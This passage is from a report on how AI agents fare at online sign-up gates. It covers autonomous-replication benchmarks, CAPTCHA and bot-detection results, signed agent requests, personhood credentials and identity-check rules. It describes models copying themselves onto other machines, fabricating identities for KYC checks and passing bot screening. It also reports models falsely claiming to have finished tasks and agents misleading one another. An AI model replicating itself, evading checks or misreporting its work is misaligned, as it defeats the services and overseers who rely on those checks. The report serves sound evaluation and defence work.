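None of the agents completed more than the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that they were far from autonomous replication, but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation. An early hint that agents might improve quickly was that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version, after training meant to make it more helpful and less harmful.

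In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a set of replication tasks. In one, the model had access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and was asked to set up an open-source language model there. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 0% on these tasks across 100 trials, though the model completed some of the steps. Because OpenAI supplied the account, the Azure task started past the point where many of the 2023 agents had failed.

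### RepliBench and what it simulated

AISI built a more systematic test the following year, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). *RepliBench* divides replication into four domains: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a protected system, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five models on them.

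The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of nine.

Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent completes a certain sign-up one time in ten. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so its pass@10 is about 65%. It clears the 50% bar comfortably, yet a user who asked it to register once would usually be disappointed. A success rate of only 7% per attempt is enough to clear the bar. (The arithmetic assumes that each attempt is independent. An agent that misreads the same button every time will fail all ten.)

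This is a reasonable measure for replication, because an agent trying to spread could try repeatedly and might need to succeed only once. It is more generous for sign-up, because a real service can record failed applications and check later ones from the same sender more closely, so the tenth attempt may be harder than the first.

Two of the families deal directly with accounts and identity. AISI's *RepliBench* post describes one in which the agent signs up for AWS, which includes confirming an email address and a code sent by text message. AISI simulated both confirmations. It ran the whole benchmark in a closed environment and, where possible, replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors with imitations. A pass therefore shows that a model can work through a long form, find a code and enter it in the right place, but not that AWS would have accepted the application,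 because the simulated confirmations don't test how AWS might judge the applicant's inbox, phone number or past behaviour.

In the other family, the agent had to get a fabricated identity past a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check. Every model failed completely. The models did well at other parts of obtaining resources. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, start suitably sized machines and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that without human help, the models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system. It also expected models to do substantially better on the identity check, because better image generators had come out since the test.

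These scores also reflect how willing the models were to do the tasks. Some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or reported that they had finished when they had done nothing. A model that declines a step scores the same as one that can't do it, so some results may understate ability. The identity failures look more like a lack of skill, since the models often tried and produced crude documents.

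### Newer scores, and routes that avoid sign-up

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, the domains that include sign-up, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought the models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

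The 60% figure describes models that are more than a year old. AISI's publications list has no later RepliBench scores, but it includes a 2026 finding that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise the usual limits on computing power. The models' age and this finding both suggest that the true figure for current models is higher. The 2026 review of loss-of-control research is also dated, because the studies it assessed come from a search that ended in August 2025. It rates the evidence for each worrying property, including autonomous replication, no higher than "weakly plausible".

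Under AISI's intended interpretation of RepliBench, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole process. The first inference depends on the model taking the route AISI had in mind. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models copied themselves onto simple target machines by breaking in, which requires no account. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that pays in Bitcoin for servers from a commercial marketplace and installs a new instance of itself on each. That result is evidence about the market more than about how well language models handle forms, because if a seller will rent a server to a program that pays in Bitcoin, failing a bank's identity check does little to prevent replication.

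None of these scores measures what a model is inclined to do. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model would try to replicate on its own. When the trends report came out, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The July 2026 incident has since made that statement out of date, though the agents involved were trying to get the answer to an exercise, not to copy themselves.

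### Agents that run accounts in public

Longer experiments on the open internet avoid the problem of simulated services, but they are much less controlled. The best known is the AI Village, in which agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals while the public watches. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. They raised about $2,000 for charity with people helping in the chat. Later, with the chat closed to the public, they recruited 39 participants for an experiment, and one agent gained 98 subscribers on the newsletter site Substack in a week.

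The organisers gave each agent a computer and a Google workspace, so the agents already had the inbox they needed to sign up for other services. Tekofsky doesn't say which of the later accounts the agents opened without help. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can run accounts for weeks than that they can open them on their own.

It also shows that the clumsier problems faded quickly. In spring 2025, o3 hallucinated that it had a phone and a budget, and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking. An agent with those faults would have trouble with almost any registration form. By winter, newer models stayed on task and recovered from setbacks, though they were still slow and somewhat unreliable. Tekofsky presents these observations as proof that certain behaviour can happen, not as a measure of how often it does.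 Each model had a single running copy whose memories affected what it did next, and the agents also misled one another.

An agent that completes registration may still lose the account. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that wrote and edited articles until Wikipedia's volunteer editors caught it by reading its work and banned it. The agent then complained on its blog that it could no longer reply on the discussion page.

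Smaller projects report far more trouble at the start. *168 Cycles Blocked*, a log of one long-running agent, reports that the agent completed 27 of its 41 goals. None of the completed goals required a credential, and every blocked goal required at least one that the agent could not get for itself. The project eventually stopped trying to have the agent obtain credentials and instead made it as easy as possible for a person to supply them while the agent worked on everything else. The log covers only one agent with one set of tools, and people whose agents register without difficulty have less reason to write about it. However, this agent was using real services, while RepliBench's tests mostly did not.

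### Which steps still stop an agent

The sign-up form itself is no longer much of an obstacle to the strongest models. Claude Mythos 5 registered on the real GitHub during the AISI incident, though it gave up at a simulated version of the same form in at least one later test. These cases show that the security check that deterred GPT-4's agent in 2023 no longer reliably stops agents, but they are too few to calculate a success rate. Nobody has published a success rate for current models on real registration pages.

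CAPTCHA puzzles have also become much less effective at stopping agents. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents now have more trouble with invisible checks on the visitor's browser and account than with the puzzles.

Some agents still get stuck because of the email address they start with. *The Signup Wall*, a log from a company run by AI agents, describes an attempt to join Codeberg, a site for sharing code. Codeberg rejected the company's address because it blocks that email provider as disposable. According to the log, the agents lacked "an email a human vouches for". They then tried to get an inbox from a more reputable provider, but its CAPTCHA never loaded properly. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the agent a good address before it starts, as the AI Village did.

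In the same log, phone codes are a further barrier behind several of the others. They did not stop Mythos 5 in the PyPI exercise, where the library relied on an email address that the agent had obtained without a phone number. Any service that treats an email address as evidence of a real person depends on the least demanding email provider it accepts, which helps explain why some services keep blocklists.

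There is little evidence on whether an agent could get its own means of payment through a bank, because researchers have usually supplied one. ARC's model had a debit card in the TaskRabbit run, as did the agent in the 2023 phishing exercise. To get a card it controlled, an agent would normally have to pass a bank's KYC check, and every model failed the KYC check in RepliBench. AISI expected that failure to be temporary and has not published a newer score, so the 2025 result is weak evidence of what current models can do. Even a much better score would not show that an agent could pass a real bank's check, because AISI described the one in its test as simple.

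## Proving that a person is signing up: CAPTCHAs and bot detection

CAPTCHAs and bot detection both test whether a human is present when a sign-up form is submitted. They don't establish who that person is, whether they already have several accounts, or whether the service wants them as a customer.

Even a perfect test of human presence would turn away some customers a company wants and admit some people it doesn't. A florist's AI bookkeeping assistant would fail the test when registering her shop with a delivery company, even though the company could easily find out who is applying and would probably be glad of her business. A worker paid by a spammer to open accounts by hand would pass, despite being anonymous and unwelcome.

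A CAPTCHA also checks for a person only when it is solved. If the florist watches her agent fill in the form and then solves the CAPTCHA herself, the test correctly detects a person, even though the agent will run the account from then on. The result would be just as correct if a stranger solved it for a fee, as a TaskRabbit worker once did for GPT-4.

Services test for a person's presence anyway because it used to be a reasonable proxy for legitimate use. If most of the software filling in sign-up forms belongs to people who want thousands of accounts, keeping software out also keeps out most of the abuse. But an agent that registers one shop for one florist isn't abusive, and a more accurate test of presence wouldn't distinguish it from software that is.

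### From distorted text to invisible scoring

In a 2003 paper, Luis von Ahn and three colleagues set out the idea of the CAPTCHA, a test based on tasks that no existing program could do. They saw a benefit even if someone wrote a program that passed, because that person would have solved a hard problem in AI. A CAPTCHA of this kind therefore works only until software can do the task.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how CAPTCHAs have changed as software has learned to solve them. Early tests showed distorted text to defeat software that reads printed characters. Once neural networks could read the text, services switched to grids of photographs and asked visitors to pick the ones containing a certain object. Image models learned to solve those too, so companies such as Arkose Labs introduced small games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons.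 Models that handle both text and images can now solve many of these. Leading models succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on a puzzle called Bingo, where the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row, and 100% of the time on one that involves selecting an animal.

Some of the older tests had arguably stopped working by 2023. The study that counted registration forms on popular websites that year also had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. People got roughly 50% to 85% right, depending on the type, while solvers described in earlier research had scored 85% to 100%. The comparison slightly favors the software, since researchers had often built a solver for one type of puzzle. Still, a test that software passes more often than people do blocks people at a higher rate than bots.

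Bot detection relies more on how visitors arrive and behave than on what they can solve. The service checks the device (for example, the combination of browser settings known as a fingerprint), the network the visit comes from, and behaviour such as mouse movement. It combines these to estimate how likely it is that software is in control. A visitor who looks ordinary may see only a checkbox, or nothing at all, while a suspicious one gets a puzzle or is refused. According to 3DTested, a technology site relaying a German report, Cloudflare's Turnstile checkbox uses mouse movements, click times and browser fingerprints.

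Most people find this much less annoying than a puzzle. But the service has to collect data about everyone to judge a few, and a person it wrongly refuses may not know what made them look like a machine.

In July 2025, a Reddit user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT's agent, which operates a web browser for the user, reached one of these checkboxes. The agent explained why it was about to tick the box, then ticked it and carried on. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* takes its headline from that explanation. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through* (2025) points out that the agent never faced an image puzzle. It did, however, pass the behavioural screening that decides whether a visitor gets one.

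The episode may have been a failure of bot detection. However, Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, found about a week later that the agent was identifying itself in the technical headers sent with each page request. If it did the same in July, Cloudflare's software could have recognized OpenAI's agent and let it through on purpose. The user's post doesn't show which happened. In either case, an agent declared that it was not a robot, and the website's owner may have taken that as evidence of a human visitor.

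### How current agents score on the puzzles

In May 2025, people were still clearly better than AI agents at solving CAPTCHAs like those in common use. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark with 20 types of puzzle, found a success rate of 93.3% for people and far lower rates for every agent. Less than a year later, Liu and colleagues, including some of the benchmark's creators, concluded that newer models had overcome the barrier it measured.

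Results on other collections of puzzles are mixed but support the same conclusion. In *COGNITION* (2025), the strongest models solved about 50% to 60% of the puzzles on the first try, and solved the simple recognition puzzles reliably and cheaply. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on uncluttered pages and 79% on pages with distracting content around the puzzle.

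Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle because older ones had failed. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Part of this gap comes from how the puzzles were chosen. The team kept a type only if, in a pilot, people passed it more than 90% of the time and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed it less than 30% of the time. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but the result can't show how models compare with people in general.

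The lead has already shrunk. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) lists the model Seed-2.0-Pro at 20.4% on the same benchmark. Some of the increase could come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, especially since the report lists Claude Opus 4.6 at only 2.8%.

The newest benchmark, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026), tests whether agents can reason about space by acting on what they see. It has 125 puzzles, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor, that the player solves by clicking and dragging. People solved 94.1%, taking about half a minute each, and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. GPT-6 Astra was also less consistent across the three versions of each puzzle, solving all three for 58.4% of the puzzles, compared with 84.8% for people.

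The human score comes from three of the paper's authors, who hadn't worked on the puzzles but are hardly typical of the people who sign up for websites. The models' scores may be somewhat low, since the researchers ran most of them at a medium level of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2% on one of the three sets at its highest reasoning level.

Ding and colleagues also trained a small model on 55,000 worked solutions to puzzles from the same generators. Its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, the best of the much larger open models they tested. So a new type of puzzle that is hard for today's models may not stay hard for long, because anyone who can collect enough solved examples can train a model on them.

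All of these figures measure the ability to solve CAPTCHAs. Ding and colleagues told the models they had permission to do so, and refusals affected very few results. An agent in ordinary use might decline or hand the puzzle back to its user.

On the evidence so far, checking how a visitor reached the answer works better than making the puzzle harder. In a second test, Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags before it were consistent with someone solving the puzzle. On the eight types of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to about 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 45%. This fits the earlier finding in *Broken Gates* that invisible checks now give agents more trouble than puzzles do.

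The result has two weaknesses as evidence for bot detection. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the main results include no score for people. Without a human score, we can't tell how many customers the check would also stop. A check that stops three-quarters of agents is much less attractive if it also stops a fifth of customers.

### What it costs to open one account

Spammers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs long before agents could solve them. In 2010, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the companies selling this labour and argued that it had turned CAPTCHAs into an economic matter. *Economics of CAPTCHA*, a 2010 blog post, quotes a passage from the study that describes CAPTCHAs as a low-impact measure that "adds friction to the attacker's business model", so that the service can use its more intrusive defences less often. Princeton CITP's *Cheap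 CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* makes a similar point using a price of $0.002 per puzzle. Even a fee that small raises the cost of spam, but data is needed to show whether it deters enough spam to be worthwhile.

A CAPTCHA that fails to detect software can still limit abuse by raising the cost of each account. Suppose a forum requires an email address and a CAPTCHA. In this example, with invented prices and pass rates, a new address costs a spammer one cent and each CAPTCHA attempt costs two cents in computing. His software passes nine times in ten, and after a failure he has to start again with a new address. He needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, tries per account at three cents each, so each account costs him about 3.3 cents.

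If the spammer earns two cents from each account before the forum deletes it, he loses 1.3 cents per account. Without the CAPTCHA, each account would cost him one cent and he would make a profit. The CAPTCHA is nearly worthless as a test of whether a user is human, because it lets software through 90% of the time, but it makes the spam unprofitable. The extra cost would hardly matter for the florist's agent, which needs only one account.

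The same reasoning works for a sign-up with any number of checks, or gates. Call the cost of one try at gate i cᵢ and the chance of passing it pᵢ, and suppose that an applicant who fails at any of the n gates goes back to the beginning. Getting past the last gate once takes 1/pₙ tries on average. Each of those tries requires a pass at the gate before it, which takes 1/pₙ₋₁ tries, and so on back to the start. The average number of tries at gate i is therefore 1 divided by the product of the pass rates from gate i onward. Multiplying by the cost of a try and adding up the gates gives:

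Expected cost of one account = Σᵢ cᵢ / (pᵢ × pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ)

The table applies this to an imaginary hosting company that adds a phone code and then a review by its bot-detection software.

| Gate | Cost per try | Chance of passing | Average tries per account | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | $0.01 | 100% | 2.78 | $0.028 |
| CAPTCHA | $0.02 | 90% | 2.78 | $0.056 |
| Phone code | $0.20 | 80% | 2.50 | $0.500 |
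| Bot-detection review | $0.00 | 50% | 2.00 | $0.000 |
| Total | | | | $0.583 |

Ten thousand accounts would cost a spammer about $5,800, or 58 cents each, and most of that is for phone numbers. The review has a zero in the last column because it charges the applicant nothing. It still doubles the price of an account, because it rejects half of the applications after the spammer has paid for their phone numbers. If it passed everyone, each account would cost 29 cents.

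The CAPTCHA matters far less at the hosting company than at the forum, because dropping it would lower the cost of an account by only six cents. The hosting account is also worth more to whoever opens it. Plenty of people would spend 58 cents to get a free trial with $300 of computing credit, while nobody would spend that much to post a spam message worth two cents.

The formula treats every try as independent, but services may judge repeat applicants more strictly, which would raise the cost of mass registration in particular. It also leaves out what the service loses when a check turns away honest customers.

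Liu and colleagues consider even a 50% pass rate a critical failure. They argue that a defence has to push the rate close to zero, because one successful pass may be enough for an agent to reach sensitive data. That standard is right where a single entry does the damage, but it's usually too strict for sign-up, where one unwanted account rarely does much harm and the service mainly needs to stop someone from opening thousands.

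The results show that price needs as much attention as pass rates. GPT-5.2 scored 5.9% and ran up $3,122 in fees, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.2% for $6.50. An attacker who cared about cost would not choose GPT-5.2, so the price of running the strongest model is a poor measure of how much protection a puzzle gives.

### Permitted and abusive agents can look the same

Even if a service could always identify software, it would still not know whether to let the visitor in. An agent logging in at the account holder's request and an agent run by someone who stole her password might use the same model, browser and sequence of clicks. The difference is whether she agreed, which the service cannot determine from the traffic.

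In 2026, major US banks found AI agents that they had not authorised inside customers' accounts, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report published that October (Mills, 2026). In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions.

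Many banks couldn't tell whether a customer was directing the activity in an account. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to distinguish those a customer had authorised from those that had gone rogue. The report relies mostly on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. An agent can also appear to act independently when it has misunderstood an instruction or is following a customer's instruction that the bank never saw. The report is therefore good evidence that banks can't tell these cases apart, but much weaker evidence of how many agents were out of control.

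The agents in Mills's report were logging in, not signing up. Sign-ups are probably harder to judge, because a bank can compare an agent's actions in an existing account with years of the customer's habits but has no history for a new applicant.

A service that can't distinguish good agents from bad ones has to treat them all alike. Morgan Stanley began blocking all outside agents, while most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see a customer's finances but not move money. Read-only access limits the harm from unwanted agents without requiring the bank to identify them, but it doesn't let an agent open an account. In American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, the security vendor Darwinium reports that 52% of banks can't distinguish good from bad agent traffic, compared with about 40% of organisations in general, and that blocking legitimate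 bots loses each organisation an average of $3 million a year. Darwinium sells products in this field, so its figures may well be too high.

### Agents that sign their requests

One alternative to detecting agents is to let them identify themselves. A web request already carries a line of text naming the software that sent it, but any program can put any name there. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, adds a cryptographic signature that other programs can't forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

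1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, it attaches a signature made with the private key, an expiry time, and the address where the public key can be found.
3. The service fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
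4. The service applies whatever policy it likes to that address. It might admit the agent, limit how often it can visit, or block it.

The two sides don't need a prior agreement. The service also gets a stable name for the agent, so it can remember how that agent behaved last time. A delivery company could then let one well-run assistant register customers while still blocking all other automated sign-ups.

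The signature proves only that whoever holds the private key signed the message. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can drop its address and set up another. The standard is for honest operators who want services to recognise them. A service learns nothing from a missing signature, since most people's browsers don't send one.

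The basic signature covers the website the agent is contacting but not the contents of the sign-up form. Unless the operator adds a digest of those contents, the service can't later use the signature to prove that the agent submitted a particular name or ticked a particular box.

Privacy depends on who holds the key. If a programmer runs an agent on her own laptop and signs with her own key, every site she visits can recognise her, and sites could combine their records of her. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys tied to individuals and prefer ones that represent a company or a role. A customer of a large AI company is better protected, because her agent signs with the same key as other customers' agents. But the service then can't tell her apart from the company's abusive customers, and if it blocks the address to stop them, it blocks her too.

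One fear is that a few firms will end up deciding which agents can use the web. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and the hosting company Vercel already check signatures, and OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent. Cloudflare helps write the standard, applies it for the websites it protects, and sells to agents through its arrangement with Stripe.

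Anyone can publish a key without permission, so the standard itself doesn't exclude small operators, but the lists of trusted addresses that develop around it might. Most site owners won't want to assess hundreds of agents and may accept whatever list their hosting company provides. A start-up that isn't on the list could then be shut out of most sign-up forms. It's too early to know how likely this is. The standard was still a working draft when Meunier and Major updated it in September 2026.

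### Credentials that prove personhood without a name

Signed requests help a service deal with software that identifies itself as software, but they don't help a forum determine whether a person is behind an account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show this without revealing who they are. Its 32 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

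A trusted organisation, such as a government office, acts as the issuer. It checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The applicant might have to appear in person, show a document or have a physical feature scanned. The issuer then gives them a digital credential, which they store on their phone.

When the person signs up for a forum that requires proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the phone holds a valid credential from an issuer the forum accepts. The phone also sends a pseudonym that is always the same at this forum but different everywhere else. If the person tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. The forum never receives the person's name, the issuer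 isn't told that they joined, and two websites can't use their pseudonyms to discover that they share a visitor.

In 2024, AI systems could neither appear in person at an office nor break modern cryptography, and the design relies on both limits. It doesn't test whether someone can solve a puzzle, so progress in image recognition doesn't weaken it as it weakened CAPTCHAs.

A CAPTCHA was meant to prove that a person is present at sign-up. A personhood credential shows only that a person once enrolled and that whoever is signing up has access to that person's credential. It is better understood as a limit on how many accounts can be traced to one person, without revealing who that person is. For a service worried about mass registration, that limit is more useful than a test of presence.

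The best-known working system, World ID, opened to the public in 2023. A spherical camera photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that the same person has not enrolled before. The person can then prove to other services that they hold a valid ID without giving a name. Irises make duplicates easy to catch, but nobody can replace an iris if the data leaks. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data there. Governments could also issue credentials. European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these should let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing their other details. The wallets exist mainly to prove legal identity, so they would need a further feature to enforce one account per person.

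Some people could not get a credential because they may have no documents, no suitable phone or no enrolment office nearby, or may refuse to have their eyes photographed. CAPTCHAs also exclude people, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in discussing users with disabilities. But someone who fails a puzzle can usually try another, while a person without a credential would be shut out of every service that required one.

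Having many issuers would help, and it would also prevent a single government or company from deciding who counts as a person online. But each additional issuer a service accepts lets one person open more accounts. If a forum accepts ten issuers, and each gives a person one credential, someone with all ten credentials can open ten accounts. That is still far fewer than ten thousand, so for most services this seems an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding a monopoly.

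Privacy creates a less obvious problem when people sell their credentials. Because the pseudonyms prevent services from linking accounts opened with the same credential, a spammer can use each one once at every service that accepts it. Suppose someone in need of money sells theirs for $20. To open 10,000 accounts at the hosting company in the earlier example, a spammer would now need 10,000 sellers and $200,000, compared with about $5,800 before. But if the spammer also uses each credential at 99 other services, the cost falls to 20 cents per account, less than with the phone numbers.

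An issuer can limit this by making credentials expire or by requiring people to renew them in person. It could also require a fingerprint or face scan on the phone each time the holder uses the credential. That makes a credential harder to hand over, but it does not stop a seller who keeps the phone and approves requests for a fee. Each of these measures inconveniences honest holders, and frequent in-person renewal would exclude more of the people who had difficulty enrolling.

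If the florist lets her own AI assistant use her credential to register with the hosting company, the company still gets one account from one person, which is all it needs to ration free trials. But a forum that wants its members to talk to human beings would be admitting an agent, and its software can't detect the agent from the credential. If the assistant also signs its requests, the forum will know that it is dealing with an agent, but neither the signature nor the credential shows that the florist agreed to this particular sign-up.

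## Proving who is signing up: identity checks for banks, phone numbers and cloud services

Unlike a CAPTCHA or a personhood credential, a know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes the legal identity of the person or company opening an account. If the check works, the service can connect the account to someone whom a court can summon or the police can visit, which matters most when something goes wrong months later.

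The check doesn't show who will use the account afterwards, or whether a person will use it at all. A florist might pass her bank's check and then give her AI bookkeeping assistant access to the account. The bank's records about her would still be accurate, and she would still be the customer it would call about a missing payment. KYC therefore does little to keep agents out of accounts that people have opened. It is a much bigger obstacle to an agent applying by itself, as the failures in RepliBench showed, because the agent has no legal identity to verify.

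### What a US bank has to collect

Banks have had a duty to check their customers' identities the longest. In the United States, this duty grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a law against money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress also required banks to take reasonable steps to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account.

Before opening an account, a US bank must collect the customer's name, physical address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. Americans give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or of certain other government documents. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, summarises these rules and proposes similar checks for phone companies.

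The bank must then verify these details within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can inspect documents, compare the details with a credit agency's file or a public database, contact the customer, or ask another bank. It must also check the name against government lists of known or suspected terrorists and keep the customer's information for five years after the account closes.

A bank can satisfy the rule by checking either documents or databases. Comparing a passport with the face of the person holding it gives the bank evidence that the customer took part in the application. A match in a credit file shows that the name, address and number belong to one real person, but somebody else could have typed them in.

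In June 2026, US agencies proposed extending the duty to check customers' identities to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar (*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, Federal Register, 2026). *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, gives no date for a final version.

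### What a phone company has to know

Somebody had to get a phone number from a phone company, so it is at least weak evidence of identity. How much the company knows about its customer depends on the country. Some countries require buyers to show photo ID before they can use a SIM, the chip (or its digital equivalent) that gives a phone its number.

The United States has a looser rule. Phone companies must take "affirmative, effective" measures to stop customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who those customers are, but the FCC has not specified what information they must collect. It has been more specific in enforcement cases. In 2024, it found that Lingo Telecom had wrongly certified robocalls that displayed false caller IDs. Lingo agreed to collect each customer's legal business name, place of formation, physical address and registration number, along with evidence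 that the business is real and the name of a person authorised to act for it.

In April 2026, the FCC sought comment on requiring phone companies to collect a name, physical address, government-issued ID number and alternate phone number from each new or renewing customer, and to keep them for four years after the customer leaves. Customers who make a high volume of calls would also have to state what the service is for. The FCC proposed a base penalty of $2,500 for each illegal call that resulted from a company's failure to know its customers. It took comments until late July and had not announced a final rule by early December.

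A trade group asked the FCC to let phone companies rely on KYC checks that others had already done. The FCC declined for now because it thought this could create a loophole. This matters for agents in particular because Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe depends on the same kind of reliance. If a regulator took the same view of cloud accounts, such arrangements would be much harder to run.

Internet-based numbers are a concern because a company can get them in bulk without buying SIMs. The FCC wants its KYC rules to cover internet phone companies too, since they could otherwise become a haven for illegal callers. It has also tightened control over who can hand out numbers. In December 2025, it required all internet phone companies with direct access to numbers to certify that they comply with robocall rules. Previously, only new applicants had to do so. On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted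 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

These measures are mainly about calls, while a person or agent signing up for a service only needs a number that can receive a text message. The FCC also asks whether stricter checks would reduce abuse of text messaging, but any benefit for sign-up checks would be a side effect of fewer anonymous numbers in circulation.

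### The price of a phone-verified account

The best evidence on how much a phone code proves comes from the market for fake accounts. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, sell the use of a number for long enough to receive one code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, describes an index they built that tracks daily prices for this service across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

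According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses prices from four of them at a time and keeps the others in reserve. The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies each price by 10,000 to show the cost of a mass registration.

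| Country of the number | Average price of one code | 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

At these prices, a phone code proves almost nothing about who is signing up. The US figure is close to the 20 cents assumed in the earlier cost example. A Japanese number costs about 19 times as much as an American one, which would be a serious expense for a spammer but not for someone opening a single account.

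The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The average prices don't show how much each factor contributes, so it isn't clear how much a country would gain by adopting an ID rule alone. Under such a rule, the phone company records who bought the SIM, but the online service learns only that someone entered the right code.

Prices also depend on demand, so an expensive code doesn't always mean a strict check. Codes averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with about $0.10 for Instagram. Users of the two messaging apps can see which country a number comes from, so anyone trying to influence people in a country needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. On Facebook and Instagram, where an account registered in one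 country can pass as local in another, the researchers found no link between prices and elections.

A working account can cost more than the listed price because some verification codes fail. When the team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer would need nearly five attempts per account on average. Much of the difference arises because platforms have learned to recognise and refuse many internet-based numbers. A service can therefore make its phone check considerably stronger without asking for identity documents.

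Governments have also begun to act against the vendors. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law banning SIM farms, although the law had not yet taken effect when Cambridge described it that December. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering codes for Russian numbers, though they still sold codes for numbers from other countries. A national law can apparently remove that country's numbers from the market, but if a platform accepts numbers from anywhere, people can still sign up with numbers from the countries with the loosest rules.

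### Renting computers

Unlike banks, cloud companies in the United States have no duty to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The department was concerned that foreign hackers rent American computers for an attack and then quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, which can leave investigators unable to trace the hackers.

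Under the proposal, US companies that rent out computing power would have to do the following:

- run a written programme for identifying customers and verify the identity of foreign ones
- make sure that their foreign resellers do the same
- report to the department when a foreign customer's transaction could allow it to train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks

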